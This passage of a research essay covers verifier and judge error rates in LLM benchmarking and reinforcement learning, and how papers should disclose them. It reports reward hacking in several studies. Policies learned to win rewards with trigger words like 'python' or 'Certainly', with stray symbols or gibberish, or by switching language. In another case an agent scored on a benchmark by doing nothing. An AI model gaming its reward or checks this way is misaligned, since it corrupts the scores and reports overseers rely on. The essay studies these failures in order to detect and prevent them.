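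The FPR often differs between models, as with the judge that accepted 32% of one model's wrong answers and 83% of another's. At large k, even a small difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A can solve 60% of problems within 100 samples and model B can solve 50%. If the verifier accepts 0.5% of A's wrong outputs and 1% of B's, the reported pass@100 scores are 76% for A and 82% for B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal with real models and only one answer per question. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate:

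| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen, so the raw scores ranked the wrong model higher. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the result worse, because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and each model's own. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful, since dividing by 0.09 multiplies the uncertainty by about eleven. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct sign for the difference between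 the models but not the correct size.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, authors shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Even if it includes zero, using the same rates can still give a wrong result. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and Gemma was actually only 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that corrected gap excluded zero.

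Sometimes authors can show that verifier errors are too small to explain a difference. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the slower model left 1.1% of prompts unsolved after 256 images and led by 15.6 points. False positives can add little to the score of a model with so few unsolved prompts. For them to explain the whole lead, the evaluator would have had to accept about 1.1% of that model's wrong images and none of the other model's. That rate is more than 30 times the FPR measured on mismatched pairs. A calculation like this is more convincing than a general appeal to shared errors because it shows how large the errors would have to be.

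### A best-of-3 result on SWE-bench Verified

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best-of-3 score of 78.2% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every task once. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the attempts in pairs and scored them on a 20-level scale. To avoid ties, the system averaged the levels, weighted by the probability Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each one. It then submitted the highest-scoring attempt's patch, which the benchmark's hidden tests graded.

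The best single model, Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% on the public leaderboard. The difference is seven tasks, 391 against 384. The main text gives no FPR, FNR or interval for this result.

Readers can work out some of what they need from the published figures. At least one of the three patches passed on 84.4% of tasks, or 422, and the three models' average score was 76.1%, which makes about 1,142 passing patches. If all three patches had passed on each of those 422 tasks, there would have been 1,266 passes, or 124 more. Each task with a mixed result accounts for one or two of those missing passes, so the choice of patch could affect the score on only 62 to 124 tasks.

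Picking a patch at random would have solved about 381 tasks, ten fewer than the system did. The system's result is between two and three standard deviations above chance, which is fairly good evidence that its selection works. The selection captured about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

The evidence that the system beats Opus alone is weaker. The totals don't show whether it gained eight tasks and lost one or gained 20 and lost 13, since the net gain is seven either way. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the first case and about 30% in the second. The comparison also relies on a single Opus run, and another run might score a few tasks higher or lower.

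Errors in the hidden tests add to the doubt. *TestJack* refuted 7.6% of another model's passes on this benchmark, and the same share of 391 passes would be about 30 tasks. Many of these errors may cancel. If the Opus run in the pool is the one on the leaderboard, both systems get the same verdict whenever the selector picks the Opus patch. The three leaderboard scores also average 76.1%, which suggests that the runs are the same. Where the selector picked a different patch, the errors need not cancel and could easily exceed seven tasks.

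Readers could settle most of this with a table that lists, for each of the 500 tasks, whether each model's patch passed and which patch the system submitted. They could count the tasks the system gained and lost relative to Opus, and see how often the selector chose correctly when only one patch passed and when two did. Kwok and colleagues report that their verifier ranks a successful attempt above a failed one about 78% of the time, but they measured this on Terminal-Bench, so it may not hold for these patches.

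The authors would also need to audit the patches. They could start with the tasks where only one system passed the tests, since those produce the seven-task difference. They should then check a random sample of the tasks where the two systems submitted different patches and got the same verdict, because the tests may have passed a correct patch from one system and a wrong patch from the other. They should also repeat the experiment with new attempts from all three models, and say whether they chose the models or any settings after seeing results on these 500 tasks.

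## Reporting error rates with reinforcement-learning results

In repeated sampling, a wrong verdict affects one submission or one score, but in reinforcement learning it also changes the policy, and so changes the outputs the verifier judges next. The verifier's error rates can therefore rise from low to very high during a training run, and a paper that reports only the rates from before the run won't show this increase.

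### How a wrong reward enters the update

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output's reward, here 1 or 0, with the average reward of its group. The difference, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the output's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that output. One wrong verdict changes the group's average and therefore the advantage of every output in the group.

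Suppose the verifier's errors are random, meaning that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and an incorrect one earns FPR. In a large group the average reward is the acceptance rate, FPR + accuracy × J, where J is again Youden's index, 1 − FPR − FNR. Subtracting it from the two rewards leaves:

correct output: (1 − accuracy) × J

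incorrect output: −accuracy × J

The gap in average reward between correct and incorrect outputs is J, which would be 1 with a perfect verifier. If the policy is right 30% of the time and the verifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, correct outputs average +0.49 relative to the overall mean reward instead of +0.70, and incorrect ones average −0.21 instead of −0.30. The expected update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier but is 70% as large. If J is zero, the rewards don't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. If J is negative, incorrect outputs receive above-average rewards and training reinforces them.

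Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, because verifier errors change the standard deviation too, though hardly at all in the example above. J is 0.8 both for a verifier with an FPR of 20% and no false negatives and for one with an FNR of 20% and no false positives. But if the policy is right only 5% of the time, the first verifier cuts the gap to 41% of its error-free size, while the second cuts it only to 89%.

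### What random errors do to a training run

Rad and colleagues extended this reasoning to a whole training run. In their theory, a positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect verifier, but more slowly, while a negative J drives accuracy to zero. They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the tests' verdicts. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, and the accuracies below are averages over five runs on 594 other problems. The model's accuracy began at about 12.8%.

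| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory well. The experiment doesn't show that noisy runs eventually catch up, because training stopped while they were still behind. If training includes a KL penalty, a common term that penalizes the policy for drifting far from its starting point, the theory predicts that they won't catch up and that accuracy will settle at a level that depends on J. No value of J helps with problems that the policy never solves, since there are no correct outputs to reinforce.

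At J = 0.3, false positives lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict faster learning when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened. The standard deviation explains the result better. If two verifiers have the same J, and one makes only false negatives and the other only false positives, the false negatives weaken the signal less on problems where accuracy is below 50% and more where it is above. At 13% accuracy, with the groups of eight used here, the verifier with only false negatives gives a signal about 25% stronger. False positives may therefore not do more harm when a policy already solves most of its training problems.

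### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on some property of the output, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid that property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared such errors with random ones on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer. They built faults into the verifier, trained two models for up to 500 steps, and tested them on 500 new sums with the true answers:

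| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random errors, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random errors, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
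| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

One fault in the verifier thus caused the difference between two separate runs, which ended at 85.6% and 0.6%. The policy trained with the "python" fault started at 20.6%.

The two keywords had different effects because models used them in different kinds of answers. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary reasoning that was mostly correct. Once nearly every output earned a reward, they had little left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a program they could not run and made up its result.

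A small example shows why J does not predict this. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs solve the sum in words, with 20% accuracy, and 10% write a program and guess its result, with 2% accuracy. The verifier accepts every output that contains a program and judges the rest correctly. About 12% of the incorrect outputs contain a program, so J is 0.88, higher than in any of Rad and colleagues' noisy runs. But every program earns a reward, while only a fifth of the solutions in words do. If the policy can change its style more easily than it can improve its arithmetic, it will end up writing only programs, and its accuracy will fall from 18% to 2%. J falls towards zero during training but never becomes negative.

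To predict which faults are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each output's advantage using the true answers, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger are worse than average. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

| Phrase that always earned a reward | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
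|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last model learned to repeat its instructions, which contain the phrase, instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about as harmful per output, but it was rare enough at the start that the policy stopped producing it while learning to answer correctly.

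Other results in the study also show that initial error rates don't reliably predict training outcomes. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, its initial FPR was lower than when it accepted them on both sides, yet the trained models were worse. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English had an initial FNR close to 100%, but both models still learned. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to fail. Outcomes also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the fault that ruined the other models did not harm it.

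Egashira and colleagues planted these faults in one arithmetic task, so the results show what can happen but not how often. The pattern did hold across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a judge during mathematics training, although nobody had deliberately weakened the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify as the verifier, either alone or with a small judge model that rechecked the answers Math-Verify rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised its precision on a fixed set of rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

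The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original judge but produced a worse policy. Averaged over six benchmarks, the best checkpoint scored 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, 57.3% with the original judge added and 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge added. At each checkpoint, the researchers also had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply, while GPT-4o's score did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to exploit the judge, which accepted a single symbol such as "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

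The 55.6% comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't show the collapse. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that the fine-tuned judge was slightly better than no judge. Papers should also report the final checkpoint's result.

In a separate test, the original judge also accepted 24% of empty symbols, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned one, but the policy trained with it never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find it. They had better results with xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. It accepted 0.2% of the empty symbols, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

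Accuracy on a fixed set is still somewhat informative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide and can't replace searching for exploits.

### Leaky tests in a preregistered experiment

Unit tests with gaps also produce systematic false positives, since the same wrong program passes every time. Zhang tested how these false positives affect training, using the comparison of original and newer MBPP tests mentioned earlier. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing the measurements and success criteria before seeing the results.

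Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps, five times with each set of tests, and kept everything else the same. The runs with the original, leaky tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but finished 0.20 points lower on 292 held-out tasks. The 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.42 points in favour of the leaky tests to 0.74 points against them. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, so the leaky tests met the criterion.

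In the leaky runs, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the newer tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these failing programs and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In the other cases, the newer tests were at fault, used inputs that the task did not allow, or rejected a program over a convention or a time limit. This part of the study was exploratory, and the estimate fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang revised the rules for calling a program wrong.

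The wrong programs therefore earned rewards without measurably harming the policy. One reason is that a correct program in the same group usually earned the same reward, so the update did not favour the wrong one. However, in 11.9% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the newer tests. Another reason is that the wrong programs shared no single trick that the policy could learn. On the task with the largest persistent fault, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes, and the share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests barely changed during training.

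That stability made the false positives predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with the rewards that false positives later earned on each task. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of these rewards.

False positives occurred in similar places with two other small models, and 45% of them were truly wrong for one model and 63% for the other. Zhang also ran both models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no growth in false positives, though a moderate increase could easily have gone undetected in one of the models.

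These experiments used only short tasks and three models with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The main policy improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, so the 1.5-point margin allowed for a loss from the leaky tests that would have erased most of the gain. The one-sided upper bound on that loss, 0.75 points, is still about a third of the gain. A stronger policy, a longer run or tasks with more room for shortcuts could produce an exploit that did not appear in these runs.

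### What the reassuring and alarming results rest on

Substantial evidence suggests that training tolerates noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, Qwen runs with random errors also ended close to the clean runs. The researchers in these experiments flipped verdicts without regard to how the output was written, so the errors were not tied to any property of the output that the policy could learn. Zhang's result is similar in practice, because the wrong programs had too little in common for the policy to learn a habit from them.

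The view that false positives are dangerous is based on a different kind of error, which the policy can reliably trigger with outputs such as an empty reply, a stray symbol or the word "python". These outputs can be rare before training, so the FPR measured then may be close to zero.

The two views are therefore compatible, but "noise is tolerable" needs qualification even for errors without a trigger. In the same experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the harm from Math-Verify's false negatives did not shrink with more training. Cai and colleagues simulated a verifier with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. J was at least 0.35, yet training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Authors can't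 assume that training will improve a model within the length of their run just because J is positive.

### Gains that come from the final grader

Errors in the final grader, not only in the reward, can make training look successful when accuracy has not changed. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time both before and after training, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. Before training, the model often writes its answer in a format the grader can't parse, so the FNR is 25% and the score is 45%. During training the model learns the expected format, so the FNR falls to 5% and the score rises to 57%. The reported gain of 12 points comes entirely from the change in format.

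The paper has to give the FNR separately for the starting model and the trained one. A reader who knew only the 25% and used it to correct both scores would get 60% before training and 76% after, which makes the illusory gain larger.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect in models that other groups had released. Lyu tested whether training that rewarded correct mathematics answers also improved multiple-choice results in other subjects. Lyu generated answers from the models before and after training and processed them both with the answer extractors from public evaluation code, most of which look first for a letter inside a LaTeX box, and with a single extractor that also recognises answers stated in ordinary text.

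On 500 science questions, one pair of models had a gain of 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers and 9.8 points when it read both answer forms. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, reading both forms reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain came from the format. The share of readable answers that contained a box rose from 27% before training to 58% afterward. When two language models read a sample of the full responses, with a third settling their disagreements, the estimated share of the gain due to format was 77%.

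The effect is not universal. On mathematics questions with free-form answers, the models already boxed nearly all their answers before training, and an extractor that read only the box gave almost the same gain as one that also read the text. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from the format. The 82% figure also covers only comparisons with a clear gain, and including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%. Lyu applied some of these extractors to benchmarks they are not used for in their own repositories, so the figure does not estimate how much published gains are inflated.

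Some evidence suggests that published baselines have the same fault. Lyu describes a 2025 essay in which Chandak and colleagues compared the starting accuracies reported in seven reinforcement-learning papers with the official figures for the same models. They argue that part of the reported improvement came from evaluations that scored the starting model too low, partly because of answer formats and parsing. Authors can check for this without further training by saving the outputs of the starting and trained models and rescoring them with a second extractor.

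### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the output has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no learning. But Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Lyu cites a related result from Shao and colleagues, in which a reward just for producing a boxed expression produced about half the gain from true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

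Researchers disagree about the cause:

- GRPO clips large changes in an output's probability, and this may favour habits that the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which could help it on these problems.
- The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
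- The model may simply be strong enough to improve under many kinds of training. Researchers who favour this explanation report gains on some models outside the Qwen family and argue that the effect of clipping is too small.

Whichever is right, a higher score after training does not show that the verifier's verdicts caused the improvement. To support that claim, authors can train one comparison model with random rewards and another with rewards for format alone. They should also test on problems published after the models were trained, and on more than one family of models, because by Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

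### Correcting the reward with known error rates

Published error rates can also improve training. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward with (reward − FPR) / J. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, an accepted output gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct outputs, so their average reward is 0.80 × 1.29 − 0.20 × 0.14, or about 1. It accepts 10% of incorrect outputs, so their average is 0.10 × 1.29 − 0.90 × 0.14, or about 0. An error-free verifier would give the same averages.

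This correction would have no effect in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation by the group mean and standard deviation cancels both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore skip that normalisation and pass the corrected rewards directly to the update. A small J still causes problems, as it does in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Their forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives accepted outputs a weight equal to the FNR and rejected outputs a weight of FNR − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The weights then average zero for correct outputs and −J for incorrect ones, so training works by making incorrect outputs less likely. To estimate the FNR during the run, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected outputs to the TinyV judge and scale up the number it marks correct to all rejected outputs. They assume that everything the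 rule-based verifier accepted was correct.

With real verifiers, the forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rule-based rewards in four models. In the simulation where uncorrected training reduced accuracy to 17.6%, training with the forward correction reached 31.9%. Its results changed little when the researchers deliberately gave it a wrong FNR, whereas the backward correction did worse when they overestimated the error rates.

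Neither method can remove the reward for a trigger, because both treat all accepted outputs alike. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either method on exploitable false positives. They also note that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates.

For triggers, Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty verifier with an error-free one at regular intervals. Using the error-free verifier every tenth step undid most of the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses. With "python", training still collapsed at that frequency, and preventing the collapse required the error-free verifier every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers, so the FPR stayed high even when accuracy recovered.

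### What a training paper should report

The core of the disclosure is a comparison of the same quantities at the start and end of training, measured on the policy's own outputs by the two-sample audit or a similar method. For an imaginary run it might look like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 31% | 65% |
| Score from a trusted verifier | 30% | 45% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% |
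| FNR | 20% | 5% |

The reward rose by 34 points and accuracy by 15. If the error rates had stayed at their initial values, the trained policy would have earned a reward of about 42%, so most of the rise came from changes in the verifier's errors. J fell only from 0.70 to 0.55, so a paper should report both error rates, not just J. An FPR that has quadrupled is a strong reason to read the accepted outputs and look for a shared trigger for the false positives.

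Papers should report the trusted score beside the training reward throughout the run, since scores from only the start and end don't show when the two diverged. Scoring a few hundred outputs per checkpoint is enough to reveal a large gap. If a judge model supplies the trusted score, people should also check some of its verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's outputs also fooled the judge meant to catch the exploit.

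Authors should report the types of verifier error as well as the error rate. They should say which errors recur on outputs that share a property, whether the policy can reliably produce that property, and whether the property became more common during training. If they found no such property, they should say how they looked for one.

The number of seeds matters more than usual because exploitation can depend on luck. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH. If half of all runs collapse, a researcher who trains once has an even chance of seeing no problem, and one who trains three times has a 1 in 8 chance. A paper should give results for every run, including any stopped early, at both the best and final checkpoints.

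Finally, the published score should come from a grader that did not supply the reward, applied to problems that the policy did not train on. Researchers should also measure this grader's error rates on both the starting model and the trained one.

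## Writing the verifier disclosure, and what current guidelines ask for

A verifier disclosure has four parts: the verifier's configuration, its error rates, the outputs used to measure those rates, and its known exploits. Guidelines for reinforcement learning come closest to covering all four. General benchmark guidelines mostly tell people to validate an automatic grader, without asking them to publish how often it was wrong.

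### The protocol in *Checking the Checkers*

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because they found that studies rarely describe a verifier well enough for others to reproduce its errors. They give examples but no count. TinyV, the small judge that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based matcher, improved training by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers. In another example, papers that used different final graders reported different scores for the same training method. Xin adds that papers almost never state how they configured their answer matcher.

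The protocol has six parts. The first covers the verifier's identity, version, extraction settings and verdict rate. It also covers whether the verifier judges whole responses or parts of them, and any cap on output length. Authors should describe the final grader separately. Gupta and Joshi note that answer extraction alone can change a score on MATH by up to 10 points.

For verifier errors, authors should report the FPR and FNR, or Youden's index J with its interval. They should measure these on the policy's outputs before and after training. They should also say whether the errors are random or systematic, give the rate of invalid responses, and test any judge model with adversarial inputs. One gap in this part is that it lets authors report J alone, which doesn't separate false positives from false negatives. Another is that it limits adversarial tests to judge models, although attackers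 have fooled unit tests on a large share of tasks.

The training part includes a trusted score alongside the reward, results for the best and final checkpoints and for several seeds, and both pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@k is included because training can lower it, as when training on wrong labels that matched the model's typical mistakes pushed pass@k below the untrained model's for k above 1. Gupta and Joshi also warn against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

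For evaluation, they ask for more than one model family, comparison runs with random and format rewards, recent benchmarks, a contamination check, and results for each problem and category. Averages can hide losses on individual problems. Across three models trained without an answer key, pass@1 stayed flat or rose even though 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became newly solvable.

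The fifth part applies when the policy's own majority answer is used as the answer key. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong answer seldom matches a wrong majority answer and so still correctly earns no reward. In a different run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Authors should therefore measure reward accuracy as well as label accuracy.

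Finally, authors should audit reference answers, release their code and verdicts, and filter any transcripts used to train the policy before reinforcement learning. In one experiment, six models were trained on transcripts of which 1.2% contained reward hacking, and two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Nine metrics from robotics

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers that judge robot behaviour. Benchmarks for these verifiers usually report a single agreement rate, the share of robot runs on which the verifier and a person give the same verdict. That number doesn't show which one was wrong when they disagreed, how wide the confidence interval is, or what kind of run the researchers used. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between real and model-generated video.

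An agreement rate can also look high when few outputs are correct. In the earlier worked audit of 10,000 outputs, the verifier agreed with the reference standard on 94.6%, but 15% of the outputs it accepted were wrong. A verifier that rejected every output would have agreed on 80.6%.

Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics to replace the single rate:

| Metric | What authors report | Use of the verifier's score |
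|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | The number behind each success rate | Selecting data or ranking |
| Error rate by type | False positives and false negatives, with label counts | Selecting data or ranking |
| Type of run | Human-operated, scripted, or from the policy under test | Selecting data or ranking |
| Human agreement | Verifier with people, and two people with each other | Selecting data or ranking |
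| Calibration | The gap between scores and observed success rates | Selecting data or ranking |
| Transfer | The change in error on a new type of robot | Selecting data or ranking |
| Transferred gain | The share of the reward gain that other verifiers confirm | Training reward or live control |
| Error over training | Error on the first and last checkpoints' runs | Training reward or live control |
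| Errors under search | Wrong runs found by searching for ones the verifier accepts | Training reward or live control |

To calculate the transferred gain, authors score the first and last checkpoints with the training verifier and with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. They divide the panel's gain by the training verifier's. In the hypothetical training run at the end of the previous section, the reward rose by 34 points and the trusted score by 15, so the ratio would be 0.44. Authors should publish both gains, because the ratio is unstable when the reward has barely changed. A panel that makes the same errors as the training verifier would also count false gains.

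Most of the first six metrics use numbers that authors already have. The last three take more work, and Wan and colleagues report that robotics researchers have not yet run such a search against a learned verifier. The list omits the verifier's version and settings, so it needs to be used with the first part of Gupta and Joshi's protocol.

### Checklists and official guidance

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use benchmarks for AI agents. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they ask developers who use a judge model to give evidence of its accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. The judge should also resist adversarial inputs. Developers who use unit tests should check them by hand and with objective measures, such as the share of the code that the tests run. If flaws remain, developers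 should estimate their effect on the scores.

A benchmark can satisfy the item on judge accuracy with a single agreement figure, without publishing an FPR or FNR. The checklist also has no item on whether the audited outputs resemble those of the models being scored.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they graded outcomes, eight had weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge, and none met every reporting item. In 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted an unchanged database as success on these tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o.

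In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a first draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three sections, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The draft comes from the agency's AI centre, CAISI, now called CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

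In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It also advises them to record the scoring configuration and code version, keep the judge's logs, and scan transcripts for cases where a model exploits loopholes. If a model does the scanning, they should compare its findings with human labels. The document doesn't advise them to publish the error rates that these checks produce.

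The Network also recommends using the same grader for every model so that scores are comparable. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a grader's error rates can vary greatly between models.

NIST separately recommends that evaluators guard against cheating by reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and setting clear rules about what a model may do. It also recommends that they share transcripts, or information about their configurations and review processes, so that outsiders can look for problems.

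The NeurIPS 2025 paper checklist, which authors must complete, has questions on limitations, experimental details and error bars, but none on the error rates of automatic graders.

The closest match to a verifier disclosure is STARD, a medical reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, whose 2015 version has 30 items. Authors following it describe the test and the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat both. They say whether the people applying one knew the result of the other, explain how they handled inconclusive results, and publish a table of the test's results against the reference standard, with accuracy estimates and confidence intervals. They also report how severe the disease was among the patients who had it, much as a verifier audit should report how hard the problems were. STARD has no counterpart to the exploit entry because diseases don't adapt to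 the tests used to detect them.

| Guidance | Configuration | Error rates | Outputs measured | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi | Recommended | Recommended, but J can replace them | The policy's own, at start and end | Recommended for judge models |
| Wan and colleagues | Omitted | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Partly, through open evaluation code | Evidence of a judge's accuracy | Omitted | Resistance to attack, and the effect of known flaws |
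| International Network | Recommended | Validation, but not publication | A representative sample | A search, but not a published count |
| NeurIPS 2025 checklist | Partly, through experimental details | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| STARD 2015 | Required | Required | Required | Omitted |

STARD is required where a journal enforces it. An author who reported error rates as STARD does and added an exploit entry would cover all four parts of the disclosure.

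### What authors disclose now

Papers vary widely in how they report verifier errors. The AlphaCode paper reported the share of accepted programs that were wrong, and Dan and colleagues counted the passes in which a model had copied its solution from GitHub. Kwok and colleagues reported a best-of-3 score of 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified without giving either of the verifier's error rates in the main text.

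Provael, a tool for attacking robot policies, prints its checker's false positive rate beside every attack success rate. Wan and colleagues report that on the one policy measured so far, the checker flagged 2 of 50 runs without an attack as unsafe, a rate of 4% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 14%. An attack that appears to succeed in 10% of runs may therefore have had no effect, and a reader couldn't tell this from the 10% alone.

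*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that try to improve on published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the final scores on data that those agents can't see, and an auditing agent inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. In an appendix, the researchers answer the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and name the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. They also mention there that they validated the auditor against human judgment, but the details are in another appendix.

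Wan and colleagues also checked 13 resources that roboticists use to test verifiers or policies. In 11 of them, researchers had evaluated the verifier on the kind of data it has to judge. In the other two, vision-language models ranked robot policies from generated video, and nobody had measured the models' errors on such video. These resources exist to support evaluation, so ordinary papers probably evaluate their verifiers this way less often.

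### A model disclosure

The following disclosure is invented. Its main error rates are those of the two-sample audit worked through earlier.

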